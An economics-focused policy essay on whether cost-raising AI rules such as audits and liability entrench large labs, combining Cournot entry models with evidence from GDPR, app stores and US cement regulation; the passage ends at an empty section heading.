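# Do cost-raising AI rules entrench large labs over startups, academics and open-weight developers?

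## The claim and what it assumes

Many AI rules allow companies to develop AI but make it more expensive. These cost-raising rules include liability for harm, compulsory insurance, audits and reporting duties. Supporters expect them to make AI safer, and some also hope they will slow its development. Critics argue that they entrench the largest labs, because rich firms absorb the cost while startups, universities and open-weight developers drop out. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in startups, made this argument in a 2024 op-ed that accused large companies of using safety regulation to hold back open-source rivals. The argument combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

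### One audit duty, four developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement starts in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Critics said that leading AI companies wanted the law and that it raises new barriers for startups (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*).

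*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of audit. At the lightest, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months testing versions of a model, reading about its safeguards and interviewing key staff. The next level takes at least months. Auditors see internal logs and records of how the company allocates its computing power, and they interview people across the safety, security, policy and product teams.

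Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI, the audit institute where Brundage works, budgets $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, an audit by five people over three months would cost about $580,000. This is only a rough illustration, and it excludes the audited company's own staff time.

That $580,000 bill would be a much heavier burden for a startup or a university group than for Anthropic. Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At that rate, it takes in $580,000 in under four minutes. A hypothetical startup with 20 employees and $10 million from investors would lose nearly 6 percent of all the money it has ever raised. If two employees spent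 the three months answering the auditors' questions, it would also lose a tenth of its workforce for that time. A university group lives on grants for particular research and has no product whose price could cover the bill, so it might publish its paper without releasing the model.

The fourth developer publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A real example is Arcee AI, a San Francisco company with a staff of 30, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder reported that Arcee trained its model Trinity Large in 33 days for about $20 million, roughly half the venture capital it had raised. The audit would add about 3 percent to the cost of that training run. Arcee could probably afford that once, but paying it every year for every large model, and perhaps to meet the differing standards of several states, would be harder for a company that gives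 its main product away.

Under the Illinois law, however, only Anthropic would have to pay. MS Law Group (2026) describes the law as aimed at "large frontier developers" with over $500 million in annual revenue. That revenue cutoff is a threshold, meaning a level of training compute, spending, revenue or capability above which a rule applies. Much of the disagreement about entrenchment is about where legislators set thresholds and whether those thresholds later change.

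### Costs, bans and licences

A cost-raising rule lets any developer go ahead if it meets a duty and pays the cost of doing so, so the rule's effect depends on how much money the developer has. A ban forbids the activity outright, and a licensing requirement forbids it until an official grants permission.

In practice, a rule that raises costs can work like a ban or a licensing requirement. It effectively bans developers who cannot pay to comply. If the rule requires an audit and there are too few auditors, developers must wait for one much as they would wait for a licence. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on specialised safety evaluation of the most capable AI. They think this field could grow fast enough to give most developers of these systems light audits, but not to give all of them the deepest kind.

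Any new duty adds to the costs developers already pay, chiefly for compute (the chips and electricity that train and run models), staff and legal work. The large labs buy compute through multi-year contracts, employ thousands of people and have their own lawyers. They are incumbents, meaning developers with large revenue or capital that are already established at or near the frontier (the most capable models existing at a given time). A startup usually rents chips with investors' money and pays outside lawyers by the hour. A startup trying to reach the incumbents' position is an entrant. University researchers share computing clusters, rely heavily on students and use a legal office that mostly handles unrelated work.

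Publishers of open-weight models vary widely in size. Arcee has 30 people, while Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies. But they share a legal position. Once other people hold copies of a model, its publisher can neither monitor how they use it nor take the copies back, which matters a good deal under laws that assign blame for harm.

### The market in late 2026

Few companies compete at the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, calls the market a two-horse race and puts Anthropic's run rate at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Google also trains frontier models. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic alone has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity. Arcee's entire training run cost $20 million, which Anthropic earns in revenue in a little over two hours.

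The AI market tends strongly towards a few firms even without regulation. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) gives the standard economic reason, which is that an AI system costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy, so a firm that has paid for development can serve millions more users cheaply. Any effect of a cost-raising rule is in addition to this tendency.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters, by some months, depending on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on a broad index of capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with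 private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

Open models can compete with the best closed models even if they lag by ten months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. The leading open-weight models also count as "frontier" under Brundage and colleagues' definition, which includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. A capability threshold could therefore cover a publisher with hardly any revenue, whom a revenue threshold would exempt.

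### The chain of claims

Written out, the entrenchment claim runs like this:

1. The rule costs developers money.
2. The cost weighs more on small developers than on large ones.
3. Some small developers leave the field, or never enter it.
4. The developers who remain are safer from challenge.
5. This outcome is bad. (Or it is good, because fewer developers race less or find it easier to agree to slow down.)

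A rule may add little cost if it requires a lab to publish safety reports it already writes for its own use. Brundage and colleagues argue that a developer that passes an audit gains customers, and that audits help insurers offer cover. If so, the developer recovers part of the expense as revenue.

The claim that small developers suffer more rests on fixed compliance costs, which do not grow with a developer's size or output. A $580,000 audit can ruin a small developer but be trivial for a large lab. But audit prices do rise somewhat with size, because a large lab has more models, computing hardware and staff to examine, and a rule can exempt small developers altogether by applying only above a threshold. Liability may even burden large labs more. A small company is more likely to be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, so the threat of a billion-dollar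 judgment matters less to it.

Even if small developers do bear the heavier burden, they may still pay and carry on. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food-safety and labour rules that big chains probably find easier to follow. The comparison is limited, since opening a restaurant does not take $20 million of computing. There is little evidence on AI itself. Brundage and colleagues say only that small startups unable to undergo even a light audit "might forgo launching products".

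A rule protects incumbents only if it removes developers that would otherwise have challenged them, or deters investors who would have funded the attempt. The closure of a startup that sells a scheduling assistant would not protect Anthropic, because the startup was never going to replace it and Anthropic would still face OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

Whether entrenchment would be good or bad depends partly on values and partly on how labs behave. Labs race when they develop faster than they would jointly choose because each fears losing to a rival. Fewer rivals may mean less racing, although two evenly matched labs may race as hard as ten. Fewer labs might also find it easier to agree on a common rule, such as a limit on the speed of development or a safety duty that binds every developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic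 will not slow down on its own and that most of its plan for pacing development needs the whole industry. Someone who accepts every factual step in the chain could therefore welcome the result that critics fear.

Slower AI development and a more concentrated market are separate outcomes, so evidence that a rule drives out small developers does not show that it slows AI. Suppose every developer must buy the same audit, whatever its size. Some startups and university groups give up, but none of them was setting the pace, and the leading labs train their next models on schedule. Those labs might even speed up a little if they hire engineers from the failed startups. A rule can also slow development while making the market less concentrated. For example, a testing duty that delays each new model by three months, but applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, would slow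 the leaders and let the followers close part of the gap.

### Concentration and entrenchment

Concentration means that a few developers hold most of a market or capability. Entrenchment is concentration that lasts because something keeps rivals from challenging it.

Anthropic's revenue run rate grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $9 billion at the end, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). OpenAI was well ahead for most of that time, with $13 billion in August 2025. By August 2026 Anthropic had overtaken it, even though the market was highly concentrated throughout. OpenAI's large share of revenue did not protect it from a rival that already had frontier models and rich backers when it started to catch up. This is only weak evidence that an outsider without those advantages could overtake the leader.

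A rule that charged every frontier developer a flat $1 billion a year would cost them far more than any audit. At the start of 2025, it would have taken all of Anthropic's revenue and, based on the growth rates that You and Bye give, about a sixth of OpenAI's. Investors might have covered the shortfall, or they might have decided that second place was not worth the money. If they had refused, the rule would have made OpenAI's temporary lead last.

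### The main camps

The debate has more than two sides. Venture investors such as a16z and startup advocates such as Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network argue that costly rules shut out new companies and that this harms the public. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, goes further and alleges regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to serve their own interests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects that charge. Brundage and colleagues want independent audits of frontier AI companies, with deeper audits where the risk is higher. Others, including John Bailey in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), would start with mandatory transparency. Some people who want AI development to slow down would accept or prefer fewer developers. Some who share their fear of the technology are more afraid of letting very few people control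 it.

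## How a fixed cost changes the number of firms

Whether a cost-raising rule reduces the number of firms depends largely on whether the cost is fixed, per-unit or charged on entry. A fixed cost stays the same when a firm produces less, so the firm can avoid it only by leaving the market. A per-unit cost grows with every unit the firm makes or sells. A firm pays an entry cost once, before it may start, so firms already in the market have either paid it or never had to.

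A written safety framework is mostly a fixed cost, since a lab with a hundred million users does not need a hundred times as many pages as a lab with one million. An annual audit is also mostly a fixed cost. Required pre-release testing costs a certain amount per model, regardless of sales. Incident reporting needs permanent staff plus some hours for each incident, and incidents increase with use. A licence or a first certification is an entry cost. Expected liability payments mostly grow with the number of people a model reaches.

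A charge on computing power is a per-unit cost, but it rises with sales only if the government charges for the computing used to answer customers' queries. If it charges for training, the bill depends on the size of the training run and is the same whether the finished model has ten customers or ten million.

The R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* gives the example of a $2 million compliance bill, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion a year and 20 percent for one that takes in $10 million. A 2 percent charge on computing would take the same share of revenue from both if they spent the same fraction of their revenue on computing. Many startups spend a larger fraction, so even a per-unit charge can take a larger share of their revenue.

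The fixed cost's share of revenue is not enough to predict how many firms will close, because when one firm leaves, the others sell more and can charge more, which helps them pay the cost. A model of the market has to include both effects.

### A worked example

Economists often use the Cournot model, in which each firm decides how much to produce, knowing that higher industry output lowers the price. With free entry, new firms keep arriving as long as they can at least break even. The numbers below follow the version with a straight-line demand curve in *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986).

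Suppose that at zero output buyers would pay 10 more than it costs to make a unit, and that each extra unit lowers the price by 1. If the industry makes Q units, every firm earns a margin of 10 − Q on each unit. A firm that makes q units gains that margin by making one more, but loses 1 on each of the q units it was already selling. It therefore stops expanding when q = 10 − Q. With N identical firms, Q = Nq, so each firm makes 10/(N+1) units. The margin per unit is also 10/(N+1). Multiplying the two and subtracting the fixed cost F gives each firm's profit:

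profit = 100/(N+1)² − F

If F = 1, nine firms survive. Each earns 100/100 = 1 before its fixed cost and breaks even. A tenth firm would push each firm's earnings down to 100/121, or about 0.83, so it stays out.

Suppose an audit rule raises the fixed cost F to 4. Five firms would each earn 2.78 before paying it, which is too little to cover it. Four firms would each earn 4 and break even, so four survive.

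If F returns to 1 and firms instead pay a charge of 1 per unit, the gap between the price buyers would pay at zero output and the cost of a unit shrinks from 10 to 9. Each firm's profit becomes 81/(N+1)² − 1, so eight firms break even.

| Rule | Firms | Output per firm | Total output | Price above original unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (F = 1) | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Fixed duty (F = 4) | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
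| Charge of 1 per unit (F = 1) | 8 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

Two rules can reduce output equally but concentrate the market very differently. The fixed duty and the per-unit charge both cut output from 9 to 8, and buyers pay the same price under either. But the fixed duty leaves four of the nine firms, each with a quarter of the market, while the per-unit charge leaves eight, each with an eighth.

Once a firm has decided to operate, the fixed duty F does not affect how much it makes, so the duty lowers output only by removing firms. In the example, any F above 4 and up to 6.25 leaves three firms making 7.5 units between them, so raising F within that range costs the firms money without reducing output. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model of competition between AI developers. In that model, a fixed cost common to all developers does not affect how their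 options compare unless it is large enough to change who takes part, whereas extra variable costs reduce the return to deployment. Supporters of audits who want slower development must therefore rely on some firms leaving or on the time audits take, which the example omits.

The direction of the result does not depend on the numbers in the example. In *Comparative statics in Cournot free entry equilibrium*, Corchón and Fradera prove that, for a broad class of demand and cost curves, a higher fixed cost never increases the number of firms or total output, and never makes the surviving firms smaller. It may change none of these, as in the three-firm range above.

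### Who receives the money, and who has already paid

Having fewer firms can even leave society better off. Mankiw and Whinston point out that a new firm takes some of its sales from existing firms. The new firm gains from those sales, but society gains little from them and bears another fixed cost. In the example with F = 1, the total benefit to buyers and firms is 40.5 with nine firms and 44 with four, the number that gives the highest total. A government could reach a total of 44 by charging each firm a licence fee of 3. Buyers would lose 8.5, but the treasury would collect 12.

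An audit that costs each firm 3 also leaves four firms, but it uses up the 12 in auditors' working time, so the total falls to 32 unless the audits make the product safer. Mankiw and Whinston also show that the case for fewer firms can reverse when firms offer different products, because a new firm then adds variety that buyers value. This may well apply to open-weight developers, whose product differs from what closed labs sell.

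An entry cost protects incumbents more directly, because they do not pay it. Suppose four firms are already in the market with F = 1, each making a profit of 3, when the government introduces a certification that only newcomers need. It costs each newcomer the equivalent of 2 a year. A fifth firm would earn 2.78 before paying F and the certification, which total 3, so it stays out and the four incumbents keep their profits. Four firms also survived under the annual duty that raised F to 4, but they earned nothing beyond their costs.

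*Free entry in a Cournot market with overlapping ownership* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) finds that when firms deciding whether to enter a market have investors in common, more overlap in most cases reduces entry and strengthens the effect of higher entry costs. This could matter in AI, where Google competes with Anthropic and also owns part of it.

### What the example leaves out

All the firms in the example are identical, so nothing determines which five of the nine leave. Real developers differ, and the ones that leave are likely to be small. Their exit would then reduce output by less than the example suggests, but the rule would be no less harmful to startups.

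The example also leaves out innovation. Output means something like the quantity of AI services sold, so a fall from 9 units to 8 doesn't measure how quickly the best models improve. Sales could fall without research slowing down.

Finally, the Cournot example assumes that firms get nothing for their compliance spending. Other models drop that assumption. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) has developers invest in both safety and performance, and treats a rule as a minimum level of spending on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which covers a provider and the firms that build on its AI model, a minimum safety standard can raise both the industry's profits and overall welfare, but the provider may leave the market if the standard is too strict. Whether a rule's benefits cover its cost therefore depends partly on how strict it is, which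 the Cournot example cannot show.

### Raising rivals' costs

So far the rule has simply arrived. A firm may also want it, even though the rule raises its own costs.

The classic case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). The trustees of a miners' welfare fund sued the partners in a coal company for payments due under a 1950 national wage agreement. The partners replied that the union and the large coal operators had conspired to eliminate smaller companies by imposing the agreement on everyone, whether or not they could afford it. According to the allegations in the lower-court case, *Pennington v. United Mine Workers of America*, the large companies had promised not to protest wage demands as long as they could match the demands with higher productivity. In a 1968 analysis of the dispute, the economist Oliver Williamson argued that an industry-wide wage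 hurt the small mines more, because they relied on labour while the large operators relied on machinery.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, turned this idea into a general condition. In their model, a dominant firm serves whatever demand its many small rivals leave. A rule that raises everyone's costs leads the rivals to supply less, so the dominant firm can sell its usual quantity at a higher price. It gains if that price rises by more than its own average cost.

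In a made-up example, buyers want 100 − p units at price p, and the small rivals together supply p units. A dominant firm with a unit cost of 10 maximizes its profit at a price of 30, where it sells 40 units and makes 800. A rule then adds 10 to the rivals' cost per unit and 4 to the dominant firm's. If the dominant firm keeps selling 40 units, the price rises by 5, to 35. Its profit per unit rises by 1, so it makes 840. If the rule had added 6 to its own unit cost, its profit would have fallen below 800.

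In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986), the condition is easier to meet when the rule sharply cuts rivals' supply but barely affects the dominant firm's costs, and when neither buyers nor rivals respond much to price. That last requirement may be hard to meet in AI, because the large labs cannot raise their prices very far if customers can switch to an open-weight model from a publisher beyond the reach of the law. The effect on everyone else is also less certain than the name "raising rivals' costs" suggests, since the price falls in some versions of the model and rivals' profits rise in others.

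In these models, the price rises because each unit costs rivals more to produce. But an audit costs a startup the same amount whether it serves a thousand customers or a million, so the audit gives it no reason to charge more or sell less while it stays in business. A large lab can therefore profit from a purely fixed cost only if some rival leaves the market or stays out.

*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) examines this case and treats compliance costs as typically fixed. It finds that a firm can gain even if its own fixed costs rise by at least as much as its rivals'. In the Cournot example, two firms survive when F = 10, and each makes a profit of 1.11. If a rule raises F to 12, the market can support only one firm. The survivor earns 25 before its fixed cost and 13 after it, so its profit rises by almost 12 even though its fixed cost rose by 2.

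It is less obvious which firm survives, since the two are identical. Hviid and Olczak argue that a firm which pushes for the rule shows that it intends to stay, because paying to raise its own costs and then leaving would make no sense. In their model, even a somewhat less efficient firm can drive out a more efficient rival.

Whether the surviving firms profit depends on the size of the increase. With nine firms and F = 1, a rise to 1.1 removes one firm and gives the other eight a small profit. A rise to 4 removes five firms, and the remaining four only break even. A large lab would therefore want a rule just expensive enough to remove a rival, and legislators are unlikely to set the cost that precisely for its benefit. And an audit costing roughly $580,000, as in the Illinois example, would not drive out OpenAI or Google.

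### When the rule does not concentrate the market

Some compliance costs grow faster than a firm's revenue. Suppose a duty costs $20,000 for a company with $10 million in revenue and $20 million for a company with $1 billion. The smaller company pays 0.2 percent of its revenue and the larger one pays 2 percent. The deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues propose for riskier systems could work this way if the largest labs have the riskiest systems.

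A threshold is a blunter way to get the same result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that regulators could limit a rule to models that take a great deal of computing to develop, because of concerns about barriers to competition. A growing company still takes on the whole cost at once when it crosses the threshold, but if the threshold were $500 million in revenue, a rule that cost $2 million to follow would take only 0.4 percent of the company's revenue at that point.

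A rule can also create trust, which unknown companies need most. A hospital may buy from Anthropic because it knows the name, and a certificate that holds every developer to the same standard helps a startup compete with that reputation. In the Cournot example, suppose certification makes buyers willing to pay 3 more per unit, so the gap at zero output widens from 10 to 13. Nine firms can then survive even if the fixed cost F rises from 1 to 1.69.

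However, the certificate has to reflect actual safety. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI seller whose customers buy only if the seller meets a visible standard. The seller meets it but does no more to make itself easy to audit. In their worked example, when customers find it hard to switch and no independent auditor has access, the seller's effort to prevent harm is 0.23, against a social ideal of 0.60. Independent audits and easier switching together raise it to 0.60. A certificate without such checks might help startups find customers for a while, but those customers would be trusting a product that was not much safer.

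The most serious objection to the entrenchment claim is that AI developers already face fixed costs far larger than the cost of any audit. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) finds that these costs push the market strongly towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone most cheaply. On this view, small firms had little chance of entering the market even without the rule.

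John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* explains why growth in demand may not let new firms in. Sunk costs are those a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Economists call them exogenous when technology alone determines them, and in that case a bigger market has room for more firms. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) gives the simplest formula, in which the number of firms is the square root of the ratio of market size to the sunk cost of entry. Quadrupling the market therefore doubles the number of firms, while a rule that doubles the sunk cost reduces ten firms to about seven.

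Sunk costs are endogenous when firms choose them to compete. Beyond a certain market size, the leaders spend more on research or advertising to win customers from weaker products, and their competitors have to spend more too. The market can then grow without making room for new firms, and may even become more concentrated. Sutton supported the theory with studies of twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Robinson and Chiang (1996) later tested it in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* and confirmed most of its predictions. Buyers do not necessarily suffer, since quality rises faster than price in Ford and Stern's simulation as the leaders spend more.

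Training runs look like a good example of endogenous sunk costs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of a frontier run was growing 2.4-fold a year, and that only a handful of large companies and governments could afford to keep up. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise linked these costs to smaller companies' inability to compete. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) put the cost of a frontier run at roughly $1.5 billion by 2026. A $580,000 audit would add about 0.04 percent to that, or 0.4 percent if a run actually costs a tenth as much. A company able to raise $150 million seems unlikely to give up over a 0.4 percent increase.

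This objection applies best to companies that try to match the leaders' spending, but some developers compete by spending much less. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that additional spending on training has been producing a smaller advantage over open models. It cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. The same audit would have added about 10 percent to that cost. Compliance costs therefore matter more to low-budget developers than to would-be frontier labs, and the low-budget developers may be the likelier source of competition for the incumbents.

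## Evidence from other regulated industries

AI laws are too recent to show how many small developers a rule drives out, or how much the incumbents gain. Economists have studied both questions in older industries. The best-documented case is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires firms to audit how they handle personal data, report breaches, and let people see or delete their data. Fines can reach 4 percent of a firm's worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

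### Websites after the GDPR

Most commercial websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host video. These vendors usually receive personal data about visitors, so the GDPR made each one a legal risk for the site. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked which vendors sites kept. Their software opened the home pages of 27,303 popular sites through a French connection 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, and logged every vendor that each page contacted.

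Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15 percent. Sites were more likely to keep large vendors. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares. It runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose by 17 percent across all vendors and by 25 percent among advertising vendors.

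Google and Facebook account for the whole increase in concentration. Among the remaining vendors, concentration fell by 6 percent. Sites that had used Google's advertising platform alongside a competitor and dropped one of the two kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Google and Facebook also lost customers, with the proportion of sites using Facebook falling from 49.8 to 45 percent, but smaller vendors lost proportionally more.

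In the Cournot example, a rule concentrates the market because some firms cannot cover its cost, whereas here the market concentrated because customers chose larger vendors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that business customers may favour large vendors because those vendors offer a better product or comply more reliably. An AI law could concentrate the market in the same way. If a hospital was held responsible for the failures of the model it bought, it might switch from a startup to Anthropic even though the startup had met every requirement.

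By the end of 2018, sites used as many vendors as before and overall concentration had returned to its old level, although advertising remained about 6 percent more concentrated. Weak enforcement may explain part of this reversal, since regulators imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6 percent a year, and Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected websites for comparison, so they could not separate that growth from the effects of the law. Their one-week result is more convincing, because about three-quarters of the drop in vendor use came within days of the deadline.

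The 17 percent increase took the index for all vendors only from 146 to 171, far below the 2,500 above which US regulators then called a market highly concentrated. But that index combines advertising sellers with video hosts, which makes the market look more competitive than it is. In audience measurement, which Google Analytics dominates, the index rose from 4,116 to 4,355.

*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, reached a similar result with more websites and a longer period. It followed more than 110,000 sites for 18 months and found that concentration rose and most vendors lost market share. Even sites with audiences outside the EU, which the law did not bind, used fewer vendors.

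The size of the fines may also have mattered. In Johnson and colleagues' data, sites with a small share of European visitors cut roughly twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. The researchers tentatively suggest that the first group earned little from Europeans but still risked fines based on worldwide revenue. An AI developer with few customers in a state might respond to a similar penalty by leaving that state.

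### Apps after the GDPR

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied product makers rather than their suppliers. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The number of available apps was 2.8 million at the end of 2017 and fell by about a third over the following year.

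A third of all apps left in the three quarters around the deadline, but they accounted for only about 3 percent of total usage. The fall in new apps probably mattered more. Entry dropped by 47 percent. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 installations dropped by 44 percent, and the number that reached 100,000 dropped by 40 percent.

The apps that never appeared seem to have been almost as promising as those that did. If developers could have told in advance which apps would succeed, they would have cancelled only the weak ones, and the number of successes would hardly have changed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the drop in entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 percent, or by 17.5 percent if developers have a slight ability to predict success, as the installation figures imply. The 32 percent loss is worth about $29 per user per year,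 compared with a privacy gain they value at $1 to $11.

This weakens the earlier argument that incumbents gain nothing from the closure of a startup that was never going to challenge them. In the app market, even the developers could rarely tell which products would become important. At the AI frontier, the cost of training makes it easier to guess which developers will matter, but a small developer with a cheaper method, as DeepSeek seemed to be, is much harder to spot in advance.

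The study's main weakness is again that it has no control group. In the year after the GDPR, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the figure ranged from 38 to 50 percent. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law affected apps everywhere, but one would also expect this pattern if the law had not caused the exits. In *Response*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) argue that the study probably overestimates the exits and that other factors may explain the changes better.

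Google's own policies may have caused the spike in app exits, since the company removed more than 700,000 apps in 2017 for breaking its rules. Janßen and colleagues argue that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain it. They also found that 29.7 percent of apps that requested access to sensitive data, such as contacts or location, left within a quarter, compared with 15.6 percent of apps that requested none. This suggests that privacy rules played a part. But 15.6 percent is about four times the usual exit rate, so either the law scared off developers who had little to fear from it, or something else was causing apps to leave.

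The evidence on entry is stronger, because new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google does not control. In an October 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had already given up.

The study does not measure concentration, so it does not show whether the largest app makers gained. The GDPR also restricted targeted advertising in addition to imposing compliance costs, and 38 percent of the surveyed developers who relied on ads reported lower revenue. An AI audit would raise costs without reducing what developers can charge, so its effect on entry could well be smaller than the GDPR's.

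### New cement plants

The clearest evidence that incumbents can profit from a rule comes from the US cement industry. Cement is expensive to transport, so the country has many regional markets, typically with four firms each. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, the main US air-pollution law, required existing plants to obtain operating permits and new plants to pass an additional environmental certification. Industry sources put the cost of each requirement at $5 million to $10 million per plant.

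*The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) uses plant-level data from 1980 to 1999. Entries fell from 15 before the amendments to four after them, and exits fell from 51 to six, so established firms were staying in the market while fewer newcomers arrived.

Ryan had no direct records of entry costs, so he modeled firms that enter, expand or leave depending on the profits they expect, and estimated which costs best explain what real firms did. The average cost of entry rose by 22 percent after 1990, from about $183 million to $223 million, while other costs hardly changed.

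Ryan then simulated a regional market with two incumbents and two possible entrants. Under the higher entry cost, all four firms were active 40 percent less often. Consumers lost $63 million, and the larger incumbent gained $33 million. That firm would still profit if its own permit cost less than $33 million, which is several times the industry's estimate of a permit's cost. A conventional cost estimate counts only spending on permits and equipment, so it would have shown the firm losing money.

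In a second simulation, the market began with no firms, and average profits fell because every firm had to pay the higher entry cost. This matches the Cournot example, where a certification required only of newcomers protected the incumbents' profits but a duty on every firm did not.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that nothing else discouraged entry after 1990. The estimated rise in entry costs, about $40 million, is four to eight times the certification cost reported by industry sources. Delays and legal uncertainty might explain some of the gap, but so might market changes unrelated to the law. The estimates are also imprecise. The incumbent's $33 million gain has a standard error of $19 million, so the true gain could be close to zero. Ryan also leaves out the value of cleaner air, which may have made the amendments worthwhile.

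### Regulation across the whole economy

The share of new businesses in the US economy has been falling for decades, and some economists blame the steady accumulation of rules. Marginal Revolution's *Federal Regulation Is Not the Cause of Declining Dynamism* (2018) quotes the economist Michael Mandel, who compares adding regulations to throwing pebbles into a stream. One pebble does nothing, but a hundred can dam the stream, and regulations can likewise become an obstacle together even if each is worthwhile by itself.

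Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, compared the amount of federal regulation in each industry with the rates at which businesses opened and jobs appeared and disappeared. They measured regulation using RegData, a dataset built from the text of federal regulations. They found that rising federal regulation could not explain the decline in entrepreneurship.

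This is good evidence against blaming regulation for the national trend, but weaker evidence about any particular rule. The cement certification could have kept out several plants without visibly affecting the national figures. A measure based on text also cannot easily distinguish a cheap reporting form from a certification that costs $10 million, and it leaves out state law, where many of the AI rules are.

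In *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019), Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In principle, new firms should enter industries with a high Tobin's Q, meaning that existing firms' market value is high relative to the cost of replacing their assets. In about 40 years of US industry data, a high Q attracted new firms until the late 1990s, but not afterward. Gutiérrez and Philippon find that lobbying and regulation can explain the change, while technology and economies of scale cannot. Regulation slowed the entry and growth of small firms relative to large ones, particularly in industries that spent heavily on lobbying.

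The two studies do not necessarily conflict. A rule that hurts small firms and helps large ones may shift business between them but barely change the industry's totals. Gutiérrez and Philippon's evidence is also limited, because industries do not receive regulation or choose to lobby at random. Large firms in an already concentrated industry have more to protect, so they may lobby more. Tobin's Q can also mislead when firms' main assets are software, data and reputation, since a high value may reflect assets that a newcomer cannot copy rather than an easy opportunity to enter.

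In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic estimated that the share of a business's wage bill spent on compliance rose with size up to about 500 employees and then declined. The entrenchment claim usually assumes that the smallest firms carry the heaviest burden. The estimates cover US businesses from 2002 to 2014 and combine data on workers' occupations with information on the tasks in each occupation.

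A likely explanation is that many rules exempt very small businesses, or that regulators seldom inspect them, while very large businesses spread fixed costs over more workers. The method may understate the burden on small firms because it counts wages but not fees to outside lawyers and consultants, whom small firms probably rely on more. It also misses people who never started a business because of the cost of compliance.

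If AI follows the same pattern, the rules will put the most pressure on labs with a few hundred employees, which are too big for an exemption but don't have OpenAI's revenue. University groups and the largest labs will be under less pressure. The mid-sized labs are also among the most likely to become serious challengers.

### Small toy makers

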